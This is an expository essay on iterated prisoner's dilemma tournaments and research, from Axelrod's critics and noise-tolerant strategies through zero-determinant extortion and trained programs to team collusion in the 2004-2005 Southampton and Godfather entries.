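Axelrod hid the length of the matches from the second tournament's entrants. In a 2011 contest run by a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, entrants knew that every match would last exactly 100 rounds. The rules, in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, set the payoffs at 7, 4, 1 and 0 and ranked programs by total points. The organiser received 25 entries. Four were always defect and two others were identical to each other, which left 21 different programs. A random program brought the total to 22.

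The winner, by a user called malthrin, played tit for tat with two changes. It permanently stopped cooperating with opponents that seemed too hostile, and it defected in rounds 99 and 100. The second-place program defected in round 100, and the third-place program defected from round 98 onwards. No program that stayed nice to the end finished in the top five.

Fifteen of the 22 programs would cooperate for at least the first 90 rounds with any opponent that did the same. When two of these met, their scores could differ only in the last few rounds, so it mattered a great deal when each one stopped cooperating. Defecting early was still a bad strategy. Always defect won 20 of its 21 matches and drew the other, but it and the program it drew with finished in the bottom two places.

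The organiser then added eleven programs written by readers of a personal blog and ran an evolutionary tournament for a thousand generations. By generation 600 only three programs were left. Malthrin's and one other defected from round 99, and the third defected from round 98. Their scores against each other were:

| | Against a program that defects from 99 | Against a program that defects from 98 |
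|---|---|---|
| Defects from round 99 | 394 | 390 |
| Defects from round 98 | 397 | 391 |

The program that defects from round 98 scores more against every opponent than either of the other two programs would. It grew from 374 copies to 1,374, out of about 2,000. As it spread, the typical score in a match fell from 394 towards 391.

This is backward induction, one round at a time. In theory it should continue until no program cooperates, but here it stopped at round 98 because no program that defected from round 97 was left. Before the contest, one participant in the discussion had simulated programs that play tit for tat up to a chosen round and then defect for good. In an unlimited population, the strategy of always defecting eventually takes over. In a population of 2,000, the programs that switched to defection earliest died out before conditions suited them, and the earliest switchers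 to survive did so at around round 80.

Knowing which round was last therefore changed which program won and made the surviving programs cooperate slightly less, but they still cooperated for the first 97 rounds. The field was small, and another set of entrants might have included the missing steps.

### What theory already predicted

The economist Ken Binmore, in a 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, made a more basic objection. Game theorists had known from the folk theorem since the early 1950s that full cooperation was one of a huge number of possible equilibria. John Nash had even distinguished games with a known end from games without one in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Flood printed those comments in his 1952 report, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a simulation settles down, it settles on one of the many possible equilibria,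 and which one depends on where it starts.

Binmore supports this with work by Linster, who reran Axelrod's evolutionary tournament in the early 1990s. Tit for tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Linster varied the starting shares of the 63 programs, it was the most common only about a quarter of the time. Linster also started from a different field, the 26 simplest programs, which have at most two internal states. From many starting points, more than half of the final population then used grim, which James Friedman had entered in Axelrod's first tournament, where it came seventh. Grim cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so forgiveness can't be essential to success.

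Niceness may not be essential either. Binmore describes much longer simulations by Probst, in which new strategies kept appearing. Programs like tit for tat did well early on but eventually lost out to programs that begin by defecting. The simplest of these, tat for tit, defects until the opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent next defects, and then goes back to defecting. Against a program that always cooperates, it defects for the whole match. Two copies of tat for tit both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so a population of them ends up cooperating even though none of them is nice.

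In 1987 Axelrod ran 40 simulations with mutation, and programs that weren't nice were thriving at the end of 11 of them. He expected them to fade once they ran out of victims, as Harrington's program had done. Binmore replies that tat for tit, which isn't nice either, doesn't need victims, because it does well against its own copies. Against tit for tat, though, it falls into a three-round cycle in which each program averages only 2 points a round. A population made up almost entirely of either one can therefore keep the other out, and which one takes over depends on the starting mixture.

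Binmore also discusses Nachbar's criticism that Axelrod's evolutionary tournament used matches of fixed length. If every possible strategy had been present, backward induction would have left only programs that never cooperate. Binmore agrees but doesn't think the fixed length affected the result, since none of the entries was written to exploit the end of a match. Linster got much the same outcome when the matches went on indefinitely.

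Binmore's complaint about method is harder to answer. He thinks a few runs of a simulation are worth very little unless someone checks how the outcome changes with the starting point and the other settings. Axelrod's 40 runs in 1987 lasted 50 generations each, whereas Binmore and his colleagues ran half a million simulations to study how people might come to divide a sum of money. They found that calculating to ten decimal places wasn't accurate enough.

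Binmore calls Axelrod's neglect of theory "almost criminal", but he also credits Axelrod with making an important contribution to it by getting game theorists to ask which equilibrium an evolving population would reach. The folk theorem doesn't answer that question, because it gives no reason to expect any one equilibrium more than the others. By 1998, Binmore writes, evolutionary ideas of this kind had become the standard way of choosing between equilibria.

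## Which strategies win when the field changes or moves go wrong?

Every move in Axelrod's tournaments was carried out as programmed. In real dealings, a payment may get lost, or one side may mistake a delay for a refusal. Even occasional errors like these lower tit for tat's scores, especially when it plays against a copy of itself.

### One slip between two copies

Suppose two copies of tit for tat, A and B, cooperate for three rounds, and then A defects by accident in round 4. In round 5, B copies that defection, while A copies B's cooperation from round 4. In round 6, A copies B's defection and B cooperates again. They continue to take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round.

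Only another slip can end this alternating defection, and it is as likely to make things worse as better. If the program due to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate in that round and cooperation resumes. If the program due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect and keep defecting, earning 1 point each per round, until another slip sets them alternating again.

Steady cooperation and steady defection each end when either program slips. Alternation also ends when either slips, but half the time it gives way to cooperation and half the time to defection. In the long run the pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting:

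(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25

Two programs that tossed coins would also average 2.25. The noise rate doesn't affect the long-run average, because rarer slips make every spell longer without changing its share of the total. Rare noise does less harm in a short match, because much of the match may pass before the first slip. If each player's move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average.

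### Recovering from a slip

One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with some probability g after the opponent defects. If g is too high, opponents can exploit the strategy.

To find the limit, suppose the opponent has been cooperating and considers defecting once. That gains 5 − 3 = 2 points immediately. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the opponent, who has gone back to cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. In a long match the defection gains nothing overall if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. An opponent who defects in every round averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g points, which is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if g is at most 1/2. The stricter limit is 1/3, so with the usual payoffs generous tit for tat can forgive up to a third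 of defections.

At that rate, an accidental defection between two copies of the strategy leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. But forgiving also lets always defect average about 2.3 points a round, compared with barely more than 1 against tit for tat.

Contrite tit for tat tracks which player defected without provocation. If it defects by accident against a cooperating opponent, it accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. If the opponent defects without provocation, it retaliates as tit for tat would, so a hostile opponent gains no more than it would against tit for tat. This works only if the program has a record of its own accidental defection. If it cooperated but the opponent mistakenly saw a defection, it treats the opponent's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, so two copies fall into the same alternation as two copies of tit for tat.

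Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. The table shows what happens when two copies play each other and the first player defects by accident in round 4. C means cooperate and D means defect, and the first letter is the first player's move.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
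| Tit for tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Contrite tit for tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a mistake as fast as the contrite strategy, without tracking which player made it. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, because one accidental defection earns it 5 points and so it keeps defecting. It does badly against always defect. When it cooperates it earns 0 and switches to defecting, then it earns 1 and switches back, giving its opponent 5 points every other round.

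The usual payoffs also put win-stay lose-shift at a disadvantage. An opponent who defects against it twice in a row scores 5 and then 1, after which both players cooperate again. The total of 6 is the same as for two rounds of cooperation, but the larger score comes first, so defecting twice scores slightly better on average if there is any chance that the match will end between the two rounds.

### Tournaments with noise

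In *When in Doubt* (1991), Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout ran a noisy tournament of 13 strategies. Players chose how much to cooperate, and noise pushed each choice up or down. Tit for tat did poorly. The winner, Nice and Forgiving, overlooked small shortfalls in its partner's cooperation and would return to full cooperation before its partner did.

Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested the remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They added generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift to the programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and made 1% of moves go wrong. The generous version did very well against the old programs, which were not designed for noise. In an evolutionary tournament, where programs that coped badly with noise died out, the contrite version did better still, because it could quickly restore cooperation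 with the survivors without leaving itself open to exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift did badly, probably because many of the old programs would keep defecting against it.

Knight and colleagues also ran the 63 original programs with 1% noise and no added programs. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and tit for tat in 70%. Otto Borufsen's program, which had rules for escaping alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a little unfair to the entrants of 1980, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if Axelrod had told them to expect mistakes.

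### Extortion

In 2012 the computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson, both new to the subject, found a family of strategies that earlier researchers had missed. A player using one of these strategies remembers only the last round, but can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does (Press and Dyson, 2012, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*). They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where a matrix determinant becomes zero.

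Some of them set the opponent's average score at any chosen value between 1 and 3. Others are extortionate. Both players can get 1 point a round by defecting, so call anything above 1 a surplus. An extortioner with a factor of 3 makes sure that its own surplus is three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson give this example:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus 3 × the opponent's |
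|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the chance of cooperating next minus the move just made, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the last column, so that column averages zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's.

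Against an opponent who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates 7/11 of the time. It averages about 3.73 points a round and the opponent about 1.91, so their surpluses over 1 point are 2.73 and 0.91. The opponent can't do better, because defecting more often lowers both scores, down to 1 each if the opponent always defects.

Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An opponent who adjusts its play only to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully and accepting the bad split. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might back down can hold out for a better split, but holding out only loses points if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Tit for tat is the member of the same family with a factor of 1, which gives both players equal scores.

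The mathematics is correct, but it concerns only one pair of players. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin soon ran a tournament of 19 strategies, including two from the new family. Extort-2, with a factor of 2, won a great many of its matches but scored few points. ZDGTFT-2, a generous relative, had the highest total score. It ensures that its own score falls short of 3 points a round by twice as much as its opponent's. It therefore can't outscore its opponent in a long match, but it gives the opponent a strong incentive to cooperate.

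When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each surplus has to be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. In the example above, the strategy always defects after mutual defection, so once two copies have both defected, they never stop. The mathematician Karl Sigmund and the biologist Martin Nowak pointed out in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that this is a problem in an evolving population, because a successful strategy becomes common and meets itself more often. They thought that the "evolutionary" opponents in Press and Dyson's title were really individuals who adapt, and that populations had to be considered separately.

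Larger fields have been even harder on extortion. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies:

| Strategy | Place | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained program | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
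| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Many opponents in this field retaliate and don't gradually learn to accept a bad deal, so most of the extortioners' rounds ended in mutual defection. ZDGTFT-2 does better against more cooperative opponents. In 2025, when Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's entries to Axelrod's second tournament, ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points a round, followed by Borufsen's program with 2.825, generous tit for tat with 2.819 and tit for tat with 2.812.

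A strategy can cooperate with its own copies and still ensure that no opponent outscores it in the long run. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call such strategies friendly rivals. They searched the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds and found that a tiny fraction qualify. One of these, CAPRI, is simple enough to state in plain language, and it overwhelmed the other strategies in their evolutionary simulations under a variety of conditions.

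### Programs trained to win

Axelrod's entrants had to guess which programs they would meet. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used a computer to search for programs that scored well against a library of more than 170 known opponents.

They used several kinds of program, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, which move between a fixed number of internal states during a match. Most of the training imitated evolution. A typical run started with 40 programs, played each against the library, kept the best ten, replaced the rest with altered and recombined copies of those ten, and repeated this for 500 generations.

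Harper and colleagues held a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained programs took the first eleven places, and tit for tat never won a repetition. The top program was a lookup table that lists a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points a round.

The top programs were nice, and they cooperated steadily with one another. Their advantage came from matches against weaker opponents that defected first. They quickly learned to retaliate against these opponents and often outscored them. They still won few matches overall. The best lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while the program that always defects outscored about 162.

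One of the trained programs remembers only the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates 52% of the time after being exploited and 12% of the time after mutual defection, and never cooperates after exploiting the opponent. It forgives some defections, roughly as a strategy should when there is noise, but it keeps defecting if a defection goes unpunished.

With 5% noise, the best score fell to 2.573. It belonged to DBS, a program by Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau that models the opponent's behaviour to judge whether an unexpected defection was an accident. DBS won at least three-quarters of the repetitions and never finished below third. The next two places went to programs trained with noise. At 1% noise, DBS did not win with its standard settings, which assume a higher error rate.

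These programs had trained against most of the opponents they faced, so their success may not carry over to new ones. In 2025, Knight and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test, a tournament of 272 strategies that added Axelrod's 63 original programs, many of them probably new to the trained ones. Eleven of the top sixteen were trained programs, led by the same lookup table. The best hand-written program, in third place, was Omega tit for tat, a version of tit for tat that detects alternating defections and breaks out of them. Two versions of Gradual were also in the top sixteen. Gradual answers each new defection with a longer punishment than the last, then cooperates twice so that mutual cooperation can resume. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result for any of Axelrod's programs, and tit for tat finished outside the top sixteen.

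Noise helped the old programs, the best of which came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entrants in 1980 wrote programs that were too elaborate for such a cooperative field, with safeguards that were of little use until moves went wrong.

### Axelrod's advice after 45,600 tournaments

Even a large tournament tests only one field of strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random selections of between 3 and 195 strategies from the library. They ran four tournaments with each selection: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings.

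No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament. Trained programs led the standard tournaments, and DBS led those with up to 10% noise. Tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in standard tournaments. Programs trained or written for noise tended to hold up best when conditions changed.

Even the choice of noise levels can change the winners. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), ranked strategies over every level of noise from 0 to 100%. The leaders ranked highly because of tournaments in which noise reversed more than half of all moves, so that a program mostly did the opposite of what its author intended. Leaving those tournaments out produced a completely different top fifteen.

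The 2024 study ends with five properties of successful strategies, which refine or contradict the four pieces of advice in Axelrod's book:

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious | No |
| Don't be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or matches are long | Yes, with conditions |
| Reciprocate cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, be generous under noise | Yes, with adjustments |
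| Don't be too clever | Being clever is fine | No |
| No equivalent | Adapt to the environment, and cooperate about as much as the average entrant | New |

There is clear evidence that being nice helps only under some conditions. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.32. In tournaments with noise, they tended to rank lower, and the correlation was about as strong.

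The disagreement over envy is partly about what the word means. Axelrod meant caring whether the other player has more points. Glynatsi and colleagues measure how closely a strategy's behaviour resembles a zero-determinant strategy's, and how often it keeps defecting after it has exploited someone. A program can do both without taking the opponent's score into account. Harper and colleagues trained their programs purely to collect points, and those programs lost or drew most of their matches. Axelrod's warning against trying to beat the other player therefore still holds, and the extortioners' results support it. The newer work does contradict the idea that exploiting weak opponents loses more points than it gains. That was true for Tester and Tranquilizer, which defected first to find out whom they could exploit, whereas the best trained programs wait for the opponent to defect.

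Later results do conflict with Axelrod's view of cleverness, though he described his own evidence accurately. Long programs did no better than short ones in his tournaments, and complex strategies written by hand have mostly done poorly since. Harper and colleagues found that DBS was the only human-designed strategy in their library that consistently did well. Complex strategies began to succeed when a computer could test thousands of variants against known opponents. A person facing strangers has no such library to practise on, so their situation is closer to that of Axelrod's entrants.

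The advice to adapt is the hardest to use, because a program's rate of cooperation is partly a result of how its matches went. In most kinds of tournament the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant, and Glynatsi and colleagues think this may explain tit for tat's early success, since copying the opponent keeps its rate of cooperation close to everyone else's. But a program that cooperated at random at exactly the average rate would match the winners on this measure and still do badly, because its opponents would gain nothing by cooperating. The advice to be generous also needs qualifying, since other things being equal, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited ranked lower in all four kinds of tournament, though this mattered much less under noise. Winners tended to forgive about half the time.

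### Why no strategy is best everywhere

Reciprocity can fail when matches are likely to be short. Two players who use tit for tat are in equilibrium only if the probability of another round, w, is at least 2/3. Below that, a player does better by defecting once, because the defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 only if there is a next round.

The limit of 1/3 on generosity comes from the same comparison. For a generous player in a match that may end, the two limits combine into

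w(1 − g) ≥ 2/3

so a less certain future leaves less room for forgiveness. With a 90% chance of another round, the most that generous tit for tat can safely forgive is about 26% of defections. At w = 2/3 it can't forgive any.

In a mixed field, defection becomes the better choice at a much lower chance of the match ending. When Glynatsi and Knight let matches end at random, defecting strategies dominated once the chance of ending after each round reached about 10% (w = 0.9). The 2/3 threshold assumes that the opponent is certain to play tit for tat, but the fields in their tournaments also contained programs that never retaliate and others that can't be persuaded to cooperate.

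Above the threshold there are many equilibria, and they need not be fair. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round. By the full folk theorem, if w is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for every pair of average scores that gives both players more than 1 and that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce. The players follow an agreed pattern of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects from then on. Even the extortioner's split of 3.73 and 1.91 can result from an equilibrium, since the exploited player still gets more than 1.

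Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987) that when w, the chance that two players will meet again, is high enough, any strategy that doesn't choose moves at random can be replaced in an evolving population. In their argument, two new strategies enter the population at once.

In a population that plays tit for tat, a few newcomers playing tit for two tats do exactly as well as the residents, because everyone cooperates. That changes when some players use suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and copies its opponent after that. Against it, tit for tat falls into alternating defections and averages about 2.5 points a round. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection, so both players then cooperate and get 3 points a round. With the usual payoffs, tit for two tats scores higher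 than tit for tat against suspicious tit for tat whenever w is above 2/3, the same range in which tit for tat is an equilibrium. Tit for two tats therefore spreads as long as suspicious players keep turning up, however rarely.

The weakness arises because nothing tests how a strategy would respond to a defection while everyone cooperates, so a strategy with a different response can spread unnoticed. Noise changes this because accidents keep producing every situation. Mistakes ruin tit for tat, but Boyd showed in 1989 that they can make a strategy that handles them well evolutionarily stable.

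García and van Veelen extended this to strategies that make random choices, showing that a sequence of newcomers can undermine any equilibrium. Newcomers can also lead a population out of defection. In a population of always defect, suspicious tit for tat also defects in every round, so it can spread by chance. If it becomes common enough, tit for two tats can enter, losing a couple of rounds to each remaining defector but earning 3 points a round with everyone else. A population that keeps receiving new strategies therefore moves in and out of cooperation, and the share of time it spends cooperating depends on how easily newcomers can move it in each direction.

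## What happens when entrants can submit teams?

In Axelrod's tournaments, each person could enter only one program, and each program played for its own score. In 2004 and 2005, the computer scientist Graham Kendall and two colleagues held new competitions to mark twenty years since Axelrod's book. They added leagues with noise and let each person enter several programs. The 2004 competition drew 223 programs, according to Wendy Grossman's Wired report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*. Some entrants realised that their programs could recognise one another and work as a team.

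A group from the University of Southampton did this best. In the 2004 league without noise, its programs took the top three places, and the first scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best program from anyone else (scores from Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Southampton also won the noisy league.

In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report that they entered four teams of 28 programs, which made up half the field. Press reports at the time gave the number of programs as 60, including the report quoted in *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004), a post on the blog Agoraphilia. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quotes the group's professor, Nick Jennings, as saying that their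 solution beats tit for tat. But the winning program played tit for tat against everyone outside its team.

### How the team worked

Every Southampton program began each match with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did. This sequence was a recognition code. Each team had one code for its leader, the program it was trying to help win, and another for the ordinary members. Once the opening was over, a program compared the opponent's moves with the two codes and chose how to play the rest of the match:

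| | Against an ordinary member | Against the leader | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Leader | Defects | Cooperates (with its own copy) | Cooperates twice, then plays tit for tat |

If we ignore the opening moves, a leader that defects against a cooperating member for 200 rounds earns 1,000 points. An outsider earns about 200 from the same member, which keeps defecting against it. Each member can therefore give the leader an advantage of up to 800 points over any outsider. The members also outscore most outsiders in their matches but earn few points from those matches. This may help explain why, in the 2004 field, programs that won more matches tended to have lower total scores.

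With enough members, even a mediocre leader can win. Suppose that the leader averages B points a round against outsiders, and that the best outsider averages a higher score, A. Slany and Kienreich's formula for the share of the field that the team needs, slightly rearranged, is

share > (A − B) / (A − B + T − P)

If the best outsider averages 3 points and the leader only 2.5, a team that makes up just over a ninth of the field is enough. The formula leaves out the points lost in the opening moves and assumes that members always recognise each other correctly.

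### Recognising a teammate through noise

A short code leaves more rounds for helping the leader, but outsiders are more likely to play it by accident. An opponent that moves at random plays any particular sequence of L moves with probability 1/2^L. With two codes, the chance of a false match is 2/2^L, which is 6.25% for codes of five moves and about 0.2% for codes of ten. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations without noise, the best length was about seven moves.

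Noise makes long codes much less reliable. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, two teammates recognise each other only if both complete their L-move codes without an error, which has a probability of 0.9^(2L). That is 35% for five-move codes and 12% for ten-move codes. The best length fell to three moves, but with codes that short, a random opponent is mistaken for a teammate a quarter of the time.

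Engineers have the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line. They solve it with error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols so that the receiver can work out the message even if some symbols arrive wrong. The Southampton group used two of these codes. The simpler one, a Hamming code, turns a four-move word into seven moves, and the receiver can correct one mistake. The other, a BCH code, turns a five-move word into fifteen moves. Any two of its 32 valid sequences differ in at least seven places, so a sequence with up to three mistakes is still closer to the right one than to any other.

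| Code | Opening moves | Teammates recognise each other | Random opponent passes as a teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 moves | 3 | 53% | 25% |
| Plain, 5 moves | 5 | 35% | 6% |
| Plain, 10 moves | 10 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Hamming | 7 | 72% | 13% |
| BCH | 15 | 89% | 6% |

Southampton used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. The BCH code uses fifteen of the 200 rounds but gave the best results in the noisy simulations.

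An opponent might also learn the codes and pose as the leader. The group thought this very unlikely, because each pair of programs met only once, and an outsider that played an ordinary member could observe only that member's code. Even after the opening, if a supposed fellow member defected more often than noise could explain, members started defecting too.

### How much the team gained

To measure the effect of a team, Rogers and colleagues added two to five team players, including a leader, to a field of 18 well-known strategies. One move in ten went wrong, and the team used the BCH code. The scores are points per round.

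| Team players | Leader | Team average | Best outsider | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.282 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.306 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.330 | 2.256 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.349 | 2.218 | 96% |

The field also contained an ordinary copy of tit for tat, which scored 2.103 when there were five team players. The leader played the same strategy against outsiders, so having four helpers raised its score by 22%. The helpers also lowered the outsiders' scores. The best outsider, Gradual, had scored 2.410 when there was no team in the field.

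More surprisingly, the four ordinary members took second to fifth place. Each gave up points to the leader, but the four could cooperate with one another for a whole match without retaliating against accidental defections. The outsiders could not tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, and most of them lost more points to noise than the members lost to their leader.

The group reports that its winning leader scored 13% more than the best rival in the 2004 competition. The 16% lead was in the league without noise. The organisers then limited each institution to 20 programs. In 2005 Southampton entered one team of 20 and won the noisy event by 5%, averaged over five runs. Many others also entered teams that year, and leaders of different teams took three of the top four places in the event without noise. Those teams did much worse under noise, and Rogers and colleagues credit their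 success there to the error-correcting code.

### A rival team and a fictitious student

Godfather, a program by Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich, won the 2005 league without noise. It led a team of twenty helpers, called Hitmen, which cooperated with it and defected against everyone else. Against outsiders, Godfather played Omega tit for tat, another of Slany and Kienreich's programs, which came third in Knight and colleagues' tournament of 272 strategies.

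They worried that an outsider might produce the recognition code by chance and then exploit a Hitman for the rest of the match, so they had Godfather and the Hitmen repeat their handshake throughout. Godfather cooperated once while the Hitman defected, and then used its next two moves to signal whether the next handshake was due after 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds, which it picked at random. If the opponent missed a handshake, a Hitman went back to defecting and Godfather went back to Omega tit for tat. Godfather lost between 5 and 9 points on each handshake.

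In 2004 Slany and Kienreich also entered a leader with 11,110 numbered clones as helpers, after an organiser indicated that groups were welcome. The organisers accepted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich calculate that another hundred would have put their leader 43% ahead of Southampton's. They may well be right, but that result would have shown only that they had entered more programs.

They entered another team under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Timișoara in Romania. They wrote his email with deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes and sent it from a free Romanian account. The organisers apparently never noticed, and the hidden team's leader came fifth in the noise-free league in 2005.

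### Can an organiser detect collusion?

The 2005 competition also had a league of 50 programs in which each team could enter only one. Omega tit for tat came second, 1.2% behind a program called APavlov, and its creators, Slany and Kienreich, looked for signs of cheating. Two of the entries at the bottom seemed suspicious because, after a particular sequence of moves, they began cooperating with APavlov and kept cooperating while it defected. But they did the same for Omega tit for tat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they hadn't arranged that. They concluded that the two programs probably had a flaw that both leading programs happened to trigger.

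Slany and Kienreich also prove that no program can detect collusion in every case, even with access to the source code. They define collusion as a pattern in which, after a given number of opening rounds, one program defects for a given number of rounds while the other cooperates. For any program M, one can write another program that runs M first and, if M finishes, cooperates for the opening rounds and then defects. If its opponent always cooperates, the two produce the pattern only if M finishes. A perfect collusion detector could therefore determine whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved is impossible.

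This proof is less of an obstacle in a real tournament, where programs have to move within a time limit. The organiser can run any two of them for 200 rounds and see whether one gives way to the other, but can't tell from the moves why they were made. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that, under their definition, a program that always cooperates colludes with one that always defects whenever they meet, even if the people who entered them have never heard of each other. A careful team could also disguise its signals as ordinary mistakes or retaliation.

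### Formats meant to stop teams

After the competitions, a group led by Baranski proposed three formats that would eliminate the helpers before the end. One is an evolutionary tournament. The other two repeat the round-robin and remove one program each time, either the one with the lowest total so far or the one with the lowest score in the latest round-robin. Helpers usually score badly in a contest without noise, and once they are gone, their leader has nobody left to exploit. Baranski's group found all three formats moderately effective.

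Rogers and colleagues tried them with noise. The table shows how often a member of their team won.

| Format | 2 team players | 3 team players | 4 team players | 5 team players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round-robin | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Evolutionary | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove lowest total | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove lowest latest score | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Removing the program with the lowest total made the team stronger. The team's helpers were near the top of the ranking, so outsiders dropped out first and the team became a larger share of the field. The last format held the team back, mainly by adding luck, since one unlucky round-robin could eliminate a good program. Even in that format, the most successful outsider won only 20% of the contests against a team of five. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the round-robins to reduce the luck, the team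 did better in all three formats than in a single round-robin.

Limits on entries work only if the organiser knows who the entrants are, and Constantin Ionescu shows how easily people can get around that. It might work better to base the prize on the total points of all an owner's programs, because the owner would then have no reason to sacrifice any of them. A leader and a helper earn 5 + 0 = 5 points between them in each round, whereas two programs that cooperate earn 6. The condition 2R > T + S guarantees that cooperating pairs earn more under any payoffs used in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

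Sacrificing some entries for another makes sense when only the top places count. Caspar Oesterheld points out in an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation that rewarding only the top places also encourages gambling, because a small chance of coming first can be worth more than a reliable place in the middle. A team gets a similar result with less risk by accepting many poor scores in exchange for one very high one.

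### Why would a program sacrifice itself?

The day after Southampton's announcement, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that the helpers have no incentive to take part. A mutant helper could recognise the leader, always defect against it and play tit for tat with everyone else. It should outscore the obedient helpers and replace them, and without helpers the leader wouldn't do well either. Shalizi therefore doubted that such teams would appear in real social dilemmas.

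In biology, he argued, helpers die out if they are unrelated to the leader. If they are related, as sterile worker ants are to their queen, the leader's offspring carry many of the helpers' genes, so helping the leader spreads those genes. Once the payoffs include this benefit, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

The objection applies even in the noisy simulations with four or five team players, where the helpers finished above every outsider. A helper could always improve its own score by defecting when its leader defects, because it would get 1 point a round instead of the 0 it gets for cooperating.

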